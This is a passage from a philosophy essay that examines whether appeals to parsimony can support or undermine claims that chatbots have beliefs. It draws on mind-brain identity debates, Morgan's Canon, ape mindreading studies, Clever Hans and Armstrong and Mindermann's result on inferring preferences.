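Smart discusses a similar objection, which he credits to Max Black and wasn't confident he had answered. He replies that someone who reports an after-image doesn't mention any special mental property. The person says roughly that something is going on in him like what goes on when he really sees an orange, and leaves open what that something is. In the same way, a person who has never heard of doctors can truly report "someone is in the room" when that someone is a doctor. If this reply works, Smart's theory needs one fewer kind of property as well as one fewer event. But then the reply itself is the argument against dualism, and parsimony comes in only afterwards.

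Lycan (2009), who remains a materialist after forty years, argues in *Giving Dualism its Due* that simplicity is a reason to prefer a theory, but only when nearly everything else is equal. Everything else is not equal here, because dualists have found many apparent differences between mental states and brain states. Materialists think these differences are illusory, but they have to show this before they can appeal to simplicity.

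Lycan also denies that anyone has found the correlations Smart relied on, and one of his examples is the belief that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square. There are no "Frenchman" neurons and no area of the brain for assassinations. If the people who hold this belief have anything special in common, it is probably a complicated set of relations to Frenchmen, assassinations and Trafalgar Square. Smart's argument was never meant to cover beliefs, though. He was a behaviourist about them and didn't claim that each kind of belief is a kind of brain process.

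David Lewis offered a different route to Smart's conclusion, and Lycan sets out a version of it:

1. Pain is whatever state has typical causes such as injury and typical effects such as wincing.
2. The state with those causes and effects is a certain state of the nervous system.
3. So pain is that state of the nervous system.

This argument doesn't seem to depend on parsimony. But Lycan points out that a dualist can reject the word "the" in the second premise by saying that an injury causes both a neural state and an immaterial pain, each of which is enough to produce the wince. Lycan finds this view silly, but his only objection is that it posits more than it needs to, so the argument still relies on parsimony. An argument for beliefs in machines that starts from the causal role of belief is open to the same reply. A dualist can accept that a chatbot's internal state plays that role, but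 say that in people something immaterial also plays it.

### Whether philosophy can borrow the justifications

Huemer asks whether anything that makes parsimony a good guide in science also supports materialism against dualism. He considers four accounts of its value.

1. Science uses parsimony and has been very successful, so parsimony is probably reliable. But philosophers have no comparable record of agreed results and successful predictions, and the argument doesn't explain why parsimony works in science, so we can't tell whether the reason applies elsewhere.
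2. There is a simplest possible theory but no most complex one. Since all the probabilities must add up to 1, very complex theories must get very low ones. For example, the levels of complexity might get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But this requires an endless series of theories, such as one new planet, two new planets, three. Materialism and dualism aren't steps in such a series. They are two of about four answers to the question of how mind and matter are related.
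3. There are more complex theories than simple ones, so each complex theory gets a smaller share of the probability. If two simple theories share a probability of 1/2 and a hundred complex ones share the other 1/2, each simple theory gets 1/4 and each complex one gets 1/200. But three theories say that there is basically one kind of state: materialism, idealism (everything is mental) and neutral monism (everything is something else). Only dualism says there are two. By this method dualism would get 1/2 and materialism 1/6. Huemer doesn't take this to support dualism, since the way of grouping the theories is arbitrary.
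4. The simpler theory allows fewer outcomes. But dualists can accept any laws connecting brain states with experiences, and materialists can accept any identities between them. Whatever correlations scientists find, both can accommodate them.

Huemer's treatment of likelihood matters most, because likelihood is where parsimony has its best justification. He gives two replies to the argument that materialism gains support by taking a risk that dualism avoids, the risk that neuroscientists will find events in the brain that no known physical cause could explain. First, materialists could respond to such a finding by positing an undiscovered physical cause. Second, a theory gains from a risk only once the evidence has come in, and nobody has yet explained all human behaviour in physical terms. The second reply still allows materialism to gain support over any dualism on which minds move bodies,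 as scientists explain more behaviour by physical causes alone. But materialism would not gain support this way over the view of Smart's main opponents, dualists who say that experiences have no effects.

Sober is more hopeful than Huemer that parsimony can be evidence for a theory of mind. He has long asked whether a rule that helps us choose between theories that make different predictions can also help when the theories make the same predictions. Velasco reports that Sober thinks it can help us choose between the identity theory and dualism, because the identity theory has fewer adjustable parameters.

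Suppose, for example, that researchers record whether people are in pain and whether certain neurons are firing, and the two always go together. A model that treats them as a single event needs no parameter for how often one occurs without the other. A dualist model might have one. Its best-fitting value is zero, so the two models fit equally well, but the extra parameter raises the dualist model's AIC by 2. If the dualist adds a law that pain and the firing always occur together, she no longer needs the parameter and the scores are equal, although she still believes in two events and the materialist in one. AIC therefore penalises a dualist only for leaving the connection between mind and brain open. Velasco also thinks that Sober is wrong about dualism, though he doesn't give his reasons.

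In 2021 Zanetti considered a different justification, which is that simpler theories are more modest, in that they claim less and so have less to be wrong about. Zanetti thinks this is the most promising way to defend parsimony in metaphysics, but concludes that it doesn't favour materialism. One possible reason is that the most modest view is that there are physical properties and that there may or may not be others. Dualists and materialists both go beyond this, dualists by saying that there are others and materialists by denying it. Brenner describes a similar argument by Uriah Kriegel, who says that modesty supports saying nothing about extra things, but not denying that they exist.

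Brenner thinks these critics' argument would also count against appeals to simplicity in science, because he knows of no good general argument that simpler theories are more likely to be true there either. For example, when physicists studied beta decay in the 1930s, some energy and half a unit of spin seemed to be missing, so they posited one new particle, the neutrino. They could have posited two particles with a quarter unit of spin each. One reason to prefer a single particle is that nobody has ever seen a quarter unit go missing by itself. But an opponent could add a law that the two particles always appear together, or say that invisible gremlins keep them in pairs. Brenner thinks only a preference for simplicity rules this out. If we accept that preference in physics, he argues, it would be arbitrary to reject it in metaphysics unless somebody can identify a relevant difference.

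The obvious difference is that scientists can test their theories. Brenner answers that infinitely many theories fit any finite set of results, so testing alone never leaves just one. He also denies that scientists use only the razor of silence. Biologists conclude that all known life has one common ancestor, largely because that is the simplest explanation of the traits that living things share. The razor of silence would have them suspend judgement about whether there was one ancestor or several.

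History offers some support for Brenner. In the nineteenth century, many people thought living things contained a vital force. Sober, in *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, says that once biologists were reasonably clear about the physical basis of life, none of them took the vital force seriously. They didn't remain agnostic about it. Velasco mentions several other examples, including phlogiston and the aether, and infers that if the soul explains nothing, there is no soul. He doesn't think likelihood or predictive accuracy can account for all such inferences. Perhaps we give these things a low probability before looking at any evidence, but he suspects any explanation of *why* it should be low will be a version of Ockham's razor.

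Brenner and Velasco make a good case that a preference for simplicity is more basic than the justifications usually given for it, since it would be hard to reject the existence of gremlins without that preference. But this doesn't support Smart's "overwhelmingly". Brenner claims only that simplicity gives *some* reason to believe a metaphysical theory, not that it is usually enough to justify belief. Velasco's principle applies only to things that explain nothing. Dualists say that immaterial states are what we are aware of when we are in pain. They may be mistaken, but a materialist who calls those states superfluous is already assuming that dualists are wrong.

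### What this means for belief

Parsimony can be evidence when accounts of belief differ about what a machine will do or how it works, as they often do. Suppose a chatbot tells a nurse that the pills are in the second of ten drawers, marks that drawer on a plan of the ward and sends a porter to it with a new supply. The chatbot may have stored the location once and used it three times, or three unconnected habits may have produced the three responses. If each habit were equally likely to pick any drawer, the chance of all three agreeing would be 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. A single stored location makes agreement almost certain, so the agreement favours it by about 100 to 1. Researchers could then test this explanation by altering the stored location and checking whether all three responses change.

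This reasoning supports a common cause, but that cause may be outside the machine. Replies in Block's lookup table, for example, match because the same programmers wrote them, so altering one entry would not change the others.

Counting parameters can help too. A researcher might explain a model's decisions by one hidden opinion about each case or by two. Smolin and Wilder found no detectable improvement from adding a second, so they had good reason to work with one. Similarly, someone who explains David Lewis's muddle about Nassau Street by positing separate stores of belief has more to adjust than someone who posits a single store. To justify the separate stores, she should be able to predict something new, such as which of his beliefs he will fail to combine.

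Parsimony is much less useful when both sides agree on what the machine does and how it works. Suppose two researchers use the same four-parameter model of a chatbot's decisions, with an AIC of 216. One calls the model's hidden number a credence, and the other says it can't be one because the chatbot isn't conscious. They disagree about what a state must be like to count as a belief, and none of the three justifications applies to that. Both views have the same k and L, so their AIC is the same. They also allow the same outcomes and posit the same causes for the chatbot's decisions.

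We can reasonably be more confident of one theory of belief than of another, even though such a theory, if true, is presumably true in all possible circumstances, so that its probability should be 1, and otherwise 0. Brenner gives the example of someone who hasn't worked out the billionth digit of pi. They should be more confident that it is even than that it is 3, although nothing about pi is chancy. The dispute is over whether a theory's simplicity should raise our confidence in it. Huemer's reasoning suggests that it shouldn't, unless somebody can show why simpler theories of this sort are more often true. On Brenner's view, it should raise our confidence a little, if other things really are equal.

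To use parsimony as evidence for a theory of belief, we have to agree on which theory is simpler. Functionalists need only one kind of state to explain belief in people, Martians and robots. Searle also requires that the state have original intentionality, which he connects with consciousness. But a functionalist may have to accept many more believers, including any robot or network of water pipes with the right organisation, so functionalism seems simpler only if we count kinds of thing rather than believers. Searle will also deny that his extra requirement is superfluous, since he thinks original intentionality explains how a thought can be about something without anyone to interpret it. Both sides would have to settle whether it does before parsimony could support either theory.

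## Parsimony used for and against belief in machines

Both sides of the dispute about machine belief appeal to parsimony. Some sceptics say that a chatbot's training explains everything it writes, so we need not suppose that it also believes anything. Some of their opponents reply that if a machine does everything a believer does, the sceptics are the ones adding something, a "real" belief that makes no difference to any evidence. Psychologists have argued about animals in similar ways since the 1890s, and their disputes help show where each argument goes wrong.

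### Morgan's Canon

George Romanes, a follower of Darwin, wrote in 1888 that dogs have general ideas, such as an idea of what is good to eat that doesn't depend on any particular food. C. Lloyd Morgan objected that a dog that takes a biscuit and leaves a stone has to recognise that the biscuit is good to eat, but need not be able to think about edibility in the abstract. According to Curry, Morgan left open whether dogs could think this way, but knew of no evidence for it, since recognising food was enough to explain all the relevant behaviour.

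In 1892 Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an action by "a higher psychical faculty" if they can fairly explain it by "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". This rule is now known as Morgan's Canon. For example, his own dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to do it again, but a passer-by might have concluded that it understood latches.

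Curry reads Morgan's Canon as a call to check for other explanations. Morgan thought that psychologists could understand animals only by starting from their own minds. A psychologist who saw a cat pacing round its bowl would ask what would make *her* behave like that, so her first explanation would nearly always be a human one. Under the Canon, she should consider others, such as a fly near the bowl, before settling on it. Morgan added that a higher explanation was acceptable if there was independent evidence that the animal had the higher capacity.

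Morgan was not recommending simple explanations either. *Revisiting Morgan's Canon* gives the example of a dog that avoids its owner's eye after she catches it chewing her shoe. The simplest explanation is that the dog knows it has misbehaved, and Morgan wanted to stop people from accepting such explanations just because they came easily.

Later psychologists read the Canon quite differently. *Reading Morgan's Canon* (Kimler, 2000) reports that they came to see it as a demand to remove mental qualities from psychology in the name of parsimony and rigour. B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist, wrote in 1938 that Morgan had used a "law of parsimony" to do without the mental states that Darwin gave to animals. This reading depends on what counts as a fair explanation. Behaviourists can always explain what an animal does by stimuli and responses if they allow contrived explanations. If every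 such explanation is fair, the Canon forbids anyone ever to say that an animal believes something. The best-known version of the rule, from Morgan's 1894 textbook, leaves out the word "fairly", which probably encouraged this reading. Behaviourism lasted in animal psychology for many years after it had stopped dominating the study of people.

Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace Morgan's argument for his rule to two assumptions. One is that any organism with a higher faculty also has the lower ones, and the other is that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. So if a lower faculty already produces all of an animal's useful behaviour, a higher one would have added no advantage, and we shouldn't expect it to have evolved. Clatterbuck and Sober think this is a good argument given these assumptions, which they don't set out to defend.

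Neither assumption transfers easily to language models. A chatbot can write a decent essay on Hume but can't find its way home as a wasp can, so it is hard to say which of its abilities are lower. The second assumption has a rough counterpart, because training tends to keep whatever improves the model's predictions. But this doesn't favour lower explanations in general, since training should favour a richer mechanism over a crude one if the richer one predicts text better.

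### Bias in both directions

Elliott Sober has objected that if animals really are like us in some respect, Morgan's Canon may lead researchers to miss it. Jerry Fodor made the same point by proposing a mock rule against explaining an action by a lower faculty if a higher one would do. Curry answers that people are more tempted to see minds where there are none than to overlook real ones. They credit even the moving triangles in a 1944 cartoon with thoughts and wishes, so it makes sense to guard against that bias in particular. One of his examples is the piping plover, which draws predators away from its nest by dragging a wing as if it were broken. Curry reports that plovers do this automatically when a predator comes near, whether or not the nest holds eggs or chicks, even though it looks like cunning deception.

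The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick would drop the Canon altogether. He thinks researchers should prefer an explanation, whether it appeals to higher or lower faculties, only when the evidence favours it. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* (2026) describes an experiment on bumblebees that provides this kind of evidence. Bees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward of sugar water. If they had only been copying, they should have rolled the same ball when their turn came. Instead they rolled whichever ball was closest to the target, though they had seen the other bee move one from further away. This counts against simple copying without relying on a general rule about higher and lower faculties. In practice, Fitzpatrick's advice is close to what Curry thinks Morgan meant.

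The primatologist Frans de Waal used parsimony to argue against the behaviourists. In 1999 he coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to credit animals with human-like mental traits. In his view, if two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that they have similar motives. Suppose a woman and a chimpanzee each hide a banana from a greedy companion. A cruder explanation of the chimpanzee's behaviour would posit fewer mental capacities, but it may require more evolutionary changes, because the two species would have had to evolve different causes of the same behaviour when both could have inherited one.

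De Waal's argument doesn't support the case for machine belief, because chatbots and people have no common ancestor. Chatbots resemble us because they learned from what people wrote, so we should expect them to sound like believers whether or not anything inside them works like a human belief. A chatbot's humanlike talk is therefore weaker evidence of belief than humanlike behaviour in a chimpanzee. Better evidence comes from what the chatbot does in situations that its training text didn't cover, and from what researchers find inside it.

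The philosopher Cameron Buckner identified a further bias he calls "anthropofabulation", which is comparing animals with a flattering picture of people, who in fact rely heavily on rules of thumb and familiar patterns. Gilestro thinks critics of AI do the same. He cites a 2025 study by Edoardo Loru and colleagues, in which six language models and a group of non-experts judged how credible news sources were. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Yet Loru and colleagues described the models' success as an "illusion of knowledge" because the models relied on word associations, and said only that the people used different and less consistent indicators. The difference in method may well matter to whether the models understand what they are judging, but anyone who argues this should apply the same standard to the people.

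### What apes expect people to do

Psychologists have argued since 1978 about whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others, an ability they call mindreading. This question is separate from whether chimpanzees have beliefs themselves, because a chimpanzee might believe that there is a grape under the cup without ever thinking about what anyone else believes.

In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a person seemed to form a false belief about where something was. They recorded where the apes looked with an infrared eye-tracker. Before the person searched, the apes regularly looked at the place where he had last seen the thing, not where it now was. Krupenye's team concluded that the apes expected him to search there because they attributed a false belief to him.

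The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested a lower-level explanation, that the apes may just have linked the person's bright green shirt with where the object was when they last saw the shirt. Krupenye's team repeated the study with controls for some parts of her explanation and got the same result. But some critics think no experiment of this kind can settle the matter, because whatever the apes do, they might be following a rule about behaviour, such as "people look for things where they last faced them".

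Velasco's review of *Ockham's Razors* describes how both sides of the debate over whether apes read minds appealed to simplicity, or something very like it. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that mindreading is the more complicated hypothesis. Everyone agrees that apes notice where a person is facing and predict what he will do, but the mindreading hypothesis adds a step in between, in which the ape represents what the person thinks. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call replied that mindreading explains the results of many different experiments at once, whereas their opponents may need a new behavioural rule for each.

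Andrew Whiten compared the hypotheses by counting the causal arrows in each. Suppose an ape uses four cues, such as which way a person is facing and whether something blocks his view, to predict four kinds of behaviour. If each cue leads directly to each prediction, there are 4 × 4 = 16 arrows. If the cues all feed into one judgement about what the person thinks, and that judgement leads to all the predictions, there are 4 + 4 = 8. But with one cue and one prediction, the direct route has one arrow and the mindreading route has two. So which hypothesis is simpler by this count depends on how much behaviour we are trying to explain.

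Sober rejects counting arrows. He treats the hypotheses as statistical models and says that the mindreading hypothesis has an extra adjustable parameter, which makes it less parsimonious but more unifying. Velasco thinks it would make just as much sense to say that two kinds of simplicity conflict, and that it often isn't clear which of two theories is simpler. He seems right. Better experiments look more promising than a more careful count, and Sober himself proposes a new kind. If apes already understand what people can and can't see, they should cope with an unfamiliar kind of screen or mask, whereas a rule written to fit the last experiment gives no reason to expect that they would.

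Heyes has also warned against two opposite mistakes in this research. One is "association-blindness", or failing to consider that an animal may have learned a complex behaviour by simple association. The other is "simple-mindedness", or assuming that an explanation by association is better than a more cognitive one. Both are also common in arguments about chatbots. Someone impressed by a model's answer may never ask whether it was in the training data, while someone else may assume that it must have been.

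### The argument that belief is superfluous

Grzankowski and colleagues examine a family of arguments that mental states are superfluous in explaining what language models do. Applied to belief, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. When a chatbot writes "The pharmacy shuts at six", it seems to be saying something it believes.
2. The chatbot is a system for predicting the next token, and that fully explains why it wrote the sentence.
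3. A belief would add nothing to the explanation, and we shouldn't posit what adds nothing.
4. So the sentence gives us no reason to think that the chatbot believes anything.

This conclusion is about evidence. To go further and claim that the chatbot has *no* beliefs, a sceptic needs what Sober calls the razor of denial, or some other reason to think that chatbots are unlikely to have beliefs.

Grzankowski and colleagues say that an argument like this works only if the non-mental explanation is incompatible with the mental one and is also the better of the two.

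### Whether the explanations compete

Suppose a man picks up his umbrella on the way out. A physiologist might trace the nerve impulses from his eyes to his brain and on to his hand. His wife might say that he thinks it's going to rain. Most people would accept both explanations. If explanations by mechanism always competed with explanations by belief, physiology would leave us no reason to credit people with beliefs either. Gilestro makes the same point about the claim that language models "just" predict tokens, since one could equally say that brains just pass electrical signals along.

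The sceptic must therefore either accept the parsimony argument for people too or explain why it applies only to machines. Eliminativists might accept it for people, but few others would. Fodor wrote that it would be "the end of the world" if his wanting something weren't literally part of what makes him reach for it.

There is, however, a serious argument that the explanations compete even in people. If nerve impulses are enough to make the man's arm move, his belief seems not to cause the movement, unless the movement has two causes that were each sufficient. Grzankowski and colleagues say that many philosophers would rather accept two causes than deny that beliefs cause actions. Smart's account of sensations suggests a simpler answer, that the belief is a state of the man's brain, so there is only one cause, described in two ways. Many functionalists would say something similar about beliefs,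 and could say it about a machine. On that view, a belief is not an extra thing inside a chatbot, just as a traffic jam is not an extra thing on a road full of cars.

A sceptic could try to account for the difference by saying that people don't posit their own beliefs to explain anything. A woman who looks at the sky and concludes that it will rain is aware of thinking so. Other people have bodies and brains much like hers, so she can reasonably suppose that they have beliefs too. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that we have less evidence in a chatbot's case, but they quote Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal. We wouldn't need to see her to conclude that she had a mind, and Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to change our opinion just because she turned out to be a machine. The example is less convincing if the machine learned to write letters from millions of other people's letters.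 Still, the sceptic's reply now rests on how little chatbots resemble people, and perhaps on consciousness, rather than on the fact that chatbots predict tokens.

Knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't show how it does so. To continue "2 + 2 =" correctly, a model might have memorised the answer or it might add. Gilestro cites work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on networks that learned a kind of clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. During training, the networks went from memorising answers to calculating them by a method based on trigonometry. "It predicts the next token" was true of them before and after the change, so that description can't establish whether a network calculates.

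Some non-mental explanations compete with belief. Suppose a chatbot writes "The pharmacy shuts at six" because that exact sentence occurred many times in its training data, and nothing else it does depends on when the pharmacy shuts. Then there is no good reason to credit it with the belief. But suppose it also tells one user to leave by half past five, sends another who can't get there before seven to the hospital instead, and changes both answers when told that the pharmacy now shuts at five. A memorised sentence doesn't explain all of that, and such behaviour is evidence that the chatbot has the belief.

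Grzankowski and colleagues think training plausibly competes with the mental explanation in one case, when a model says that it is conscious. Its training data contains countless descriptions of people's experiences, which seems enough to explain why it can produce another. The same might be true when a chatbot says it believes in God. Both examples concern what a model says about itself, so they give us a reason to distrust such remarks, but not to ignore how the model uses a fact about closing times.

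### Whether prediction is the better explanation

Even where the explanations compete, the one that posits less is preferable only if they are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that they are not, because "it predicts the next token" fits anything a model could write. They compare it with explaining everything people do as matter in motion, which is true but doesn't help predict what a person will do next.

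Their own example is a test psychologists give to children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a language model answers "in the basket" because it can work out what people believe, we should expect it to succeed on other tasks that need the same ability. Explaining the answer as next-token prediction gives us no reason to expect that success.

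A sceptic may argue that if a model only predicts the next token, it should fail when somebody changes the details of the story, as some models have. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model is matching superficial patterns. A next-token predictor might do that, or it might reason about Sally, the character in the story. This is a good reply, and it shows that the sceptic should defend the pattern-matching hypothesis, which is a real rival to belief and makes testable predictions, unlike the general claim that the model predicts tokens.

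The mechanical explanation predicts nothing when it is only a slogan, but someone with all of a model's weights and enough computing power could calculate the exact probability of every token it might write next. No account of the model's beliefs could match that precision. The calculation still leaves out the fact that the model's answers to many differently worded questions about the pharmacy will fit the same closing time. Dennett thought Nozick's Martians would miss patterns of this kind. The better explanation depends on what we want it for. An engineer looking for a fault may prefer the calculation, while someone deciding when to leave for the pharmacy will prefer the explanation in terms of beliefs.

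The argument from next-token prediction fails as a general argument against machines having beliefs, but it is still useful for demanding better evidence in particular cases. Curry thinks Morgan meant his Canon to be used this way.

### Gilestro's argument that the sceptic posits too much

Gilestro thinks parsimony favours the other side. He is writing about intelligence rather than belief, and he defines it as the ability to reach goals flexibly in many different environments, including new ones. Many critics accept that language models perform well but say they only mimic intelligence. Gilestro points out that to mimic something is to resemble it while lacking something it has. So the critics must think people have some further property, which he calls E, that the models lack.

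He then asks what difference E makes. Let F be the claim that a system has all the abilities in question. If E makes no difference to how the system behaves or to what researchers could find inside it, then

P(evidence | F and E) = P(evidence | F and not E)

By Bayes' theorem, no evidence could then change anyone's opinion about whether such a system has E. A critic who starts out 5% confident that a chatbot has E will stay 5% confident whatever the chatbot does and whatever anyone discovers about its workings. Gilestro concludes that E serves only to protect a verdict the critic had already reached, and that Ockham's razor should remove it. He accepts unobservable things that make a difference to what we observe, such as electrons and genes.

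Gilestro's argument is easy to adapt to belief. Suppose a hospital's AI agent has stored the fact that the pills are in the second drawer, and uses it whenever it is relevant, as a person would. A sceptic says that the agent still doesn't *genuinely* believe this. If she can't name any difference that genuine belief would make, the argument applies to her, and it is hard to see what she is claiming.

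Most serious sceptics can name an observable difference they expect between a machine and a real believer. Some say that the machine lacks grounding, and expect this to show when the world changes in ways that nobody describes to it. Others say that it lacks agency, and expect it not to check a doubtful fact unless someone gives it a reason to. Gilestro accepts that sceptics who specify their requirement in this way are "doing science". He asks them to choose a testable criterion before the results come in and to apply it equally to people and animals. These conditions are fair, but they won't always help the machine. For example, a sceptic could require a system to keep track of its surroundings for months and correct its own mistakes, which most animals can do.

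Gilestro treats some other objections as outside his subject, including the claims that meaning requires a body or participation in social life, because he is defending only a claim about abilities. Someone who uses his argument to defend machine belief has to address these objections, since a belief must have content. If a state must be connected to the world in a certain way to be about pills, then whether an agent has beliefs about pills depends partly on whether it has that connection.

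Sceptics can also say that machines lack something that is part of the meaning of "belief", even if its absence makes no difference to their behaviour. Nobody could tell a perfect forgery of a £20 note from a real one by examining it, but it is still a forgery because the Bank of England didn't issue it. Whether the note is genuine depends on its history, and there may be evidence of that history elsewhere. On a teleological theory of content, belief is partly like this, because what a state is about depends on how it came to exist. Gilestro imagines people finding one of our language models in an alien probe, with no record of how it was built. He suspects that many of them would be readier to call it intelligent than they are now. That may reveal a prejudice against systems whose construction we understand, but for a teleological theorist, the unrecorded history could determine whether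 the model's states are about anything.

Gilestro explicitly leaves consciousness aside, so his argument doesn't answer someone who thinks that only a conscious being can believe things. People are aware of their own consciousness, so nobody invented the idea to exclude machines. If belief requires consciousness, we remain unsure whether machines believe anything, because it is hard to test them for consciousness.

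The argument also supports machine belief less directly than it seems to. The sceptic attributes the further property E to people but not to machines, so she posits less about the machine. If parsimony is a reason to drop E, it is a reason to drop it for people as well. That leaves a state that plays the same role in a person and in a machine, with nothing further that either could have or lack. This is functionalism about belief, and anyone who rejects functionalism will say that it leaves out something real.

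Gilestro draws a more modest conclusion about the burden of proof. When AI systems could do very little, it was reasonable to assume that they lacked intelligence until somebody showed otherwise. He thinks a blanket denial now needs its own evidence, although people may reasonably remain undecided about grounding or agency if they say what would change their minds. The same seems right for belief in the functional sense. But those who say that the hospital's agent believes the pills are in the second drawer should also be able to say what it would have to do, or what researchers would have to find inside it, for them to withdraw the claim.

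## Cases where parsimony misleads

### Clever Hans

In 1904 many people in Berlin believed that a horse called Hans could do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans also seemed able to read, tell the time and recognise musical notes, and experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the explanations people gave before anyone had tested them properly.

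Some thought that the horse Hans reasoned, and others that he had only memorised a great many answers. Many critics suspected that von Osten gave secret signals with his slouch hat or with the hand he put into a pocket full of carrots. It wasn't obvious which explanation was the simplest. Under the signal theory, Hans needed the fewest abilities, and the same explanation covered all his successes, from sums to music. But nobody could find any signals, including a professional trainer who had looked hard for them. Hans also answered other people, who had no reason to cheat. Many observers found it simpler to suppose that Hans got sums right because he could add.

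Pfungst compared questions to which the questioner knew the answer with questions to which he didn't.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew | Right when he didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he couldn't. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners unknowingly leaned forward very slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly raised their heads a tiny amount, and he stopped. Pfungst could get Hans to tap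 any number by making these movements on purpose.

Those who credited Hans with reasoning had assumed that the questioner did nothing relevant after asking the question. But the memory theory was wrong too. When one person told Hans a number or a day of the week and another, who hadn't heard it, came in and asked him for it, he got only two out of ten right. A general preference for lower explanations would therefore not have been enough, because there were two and one was false. The quality of the test also mattered. With smaller blinders, it was often unclear whether Hans could see the questioner, and he was right in 72% of those cases. Von Osten counted them as cases in which Hans couldn't see, which made it look as though Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

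A chatbot can also pick up the expected answer from the way a user asks. More generally, Millière and Buckner warn that language models can give right answers for the wrong reasons, and they describe tests that work rather like the blinders. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are". A model that just matches the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Modern models mostly avoid this mistake. To rule out other shortcuts, researchers trained models only on text in which the verb was next to its subject. The models still chose the correct verb when many words separated the two.

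### Signs without their usual cause

People assumed that right answers from the horse Clever Hans had the same cause as right answers from a child. They made a similar assumption about ELIZA, a program that turned statements into questions by finding a keyword in each message and putting some of the user's own words into a ready-made reply. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Before ELIZA, replies that sounded interested had come from someone who could be interested, so people had not needed to consider another cause.

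Language models make the problem worse because they learn from a huge record of what people say in various mental states. Suppose 80% of travellers who believe their train leaves at nine say so when asked, and only 1% of other travellers do. Hearing a traveller say it favours the belief by 80 to 1. Now suppose a program trained on travellers' messages would produce the sentence 80% of the time if it had the belief and 60% of the time if it didn't. Coming from the program, the same sentence favours belief by only 4 to 3.

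Researchers who study animals look for behaviour that suggests pain. For example, a hermit crab given a small electric shock may leave its shell, but it is less likely to leave a good shell than a poor one. Unlike the crab, a language model has learned from countless descriptions of people in pain, so it can produce many of the usual signs whether or not it feels anything. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch called this the gaming problem in 2023, in writing about whether AI systems could have feelings.

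The common-cause argument, which favoured a power cut as the explanation when the lamp and the computer went off together, may therefore support the wrong conclusion. If a chatbot and a person both say they are worried, their statements probably have a common cause, but that cause may be the minds of the people who wrote the training text. Similarly, the replies in Block's lookup table agree because its programmers chose them.

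The gaming problem is less serious for belief than for pain, because many signs of belief are hard to produce without the relevant information. A program can copy the sentence "I know the way to the station" from someone else. But it needs something that functions as a map to give correct directions from any street in town, including streets that no text describes a route from.

### The simplest account of what someone wants

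Choosing the simplest beliefs and desires that fit everything a system does is not enough to avoid these mistakes, at least for desires, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people often act irrationally.

A policy π specifies what a person does in every possible situation. It can be split into two parts, a reward R and a planner p. The reward gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner turns a reward into a policy, and includes all of the person's good sense and biases. A pair of planner and reward fits the policy if p(R) = π.

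Suppose a woman takes the stairs to her office every morning and sometimes drops her keys on the way. A reasonable account is that she wants exercise, doesn't want to drop her keys, and is a little clumsy. But several absurd accounts also fit everything she does.

- She wants nothing. Her planner produces exactly these actions whatever the reward is.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, dropped keys included. The reward is 1 for each action she in fact takes and 0 for any other, and her planner simply picks the action with the highest reward.
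- She wants to avoid everything she does, and her planner always picks the worst action.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They give a short argument that the absurd pairs are among the simplest.

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.
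2. Anyone who has the policy can construct each absurd pair with a short instruction, such as "ignore the reward and do this". So the complexity of each absurd pair is at most K(π) plus a small constant.
3. So no pair that fits, however sensible, can be much simpler than the absurd ones.

The constants are small only in programming languages that can express these instructions briefly. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account was a single symbol, but that would be cheating. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible account is considerably *more* complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

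The difficulty arises whether or not the conjecture is true. For any sensible pair of desires and skill at satisfying them, there is a reversed pair in which the person wants the opposite and is correspondingly bad at getting it. Reversing both parts takes only a short instruction, so the two pairs are about equally simple. Considering how long the programs take to run doesn't solve the problem either.

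A similar difficulty arises for belief, although this goes beyond what Armstrong and Mindermann prove. Suppose a man takes an umbrella on cloudy mornings and leaves it at home on clear ones. One explanation is that he expects rain when it is cloudy and dislikes getting wet. Another is that he expects sun when it is cloudy and likes carrying umbrellas in the sun. We can calculate how much he expects to gain by taking the umbrella:

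gain = P(rain) × a + P(sun) × b

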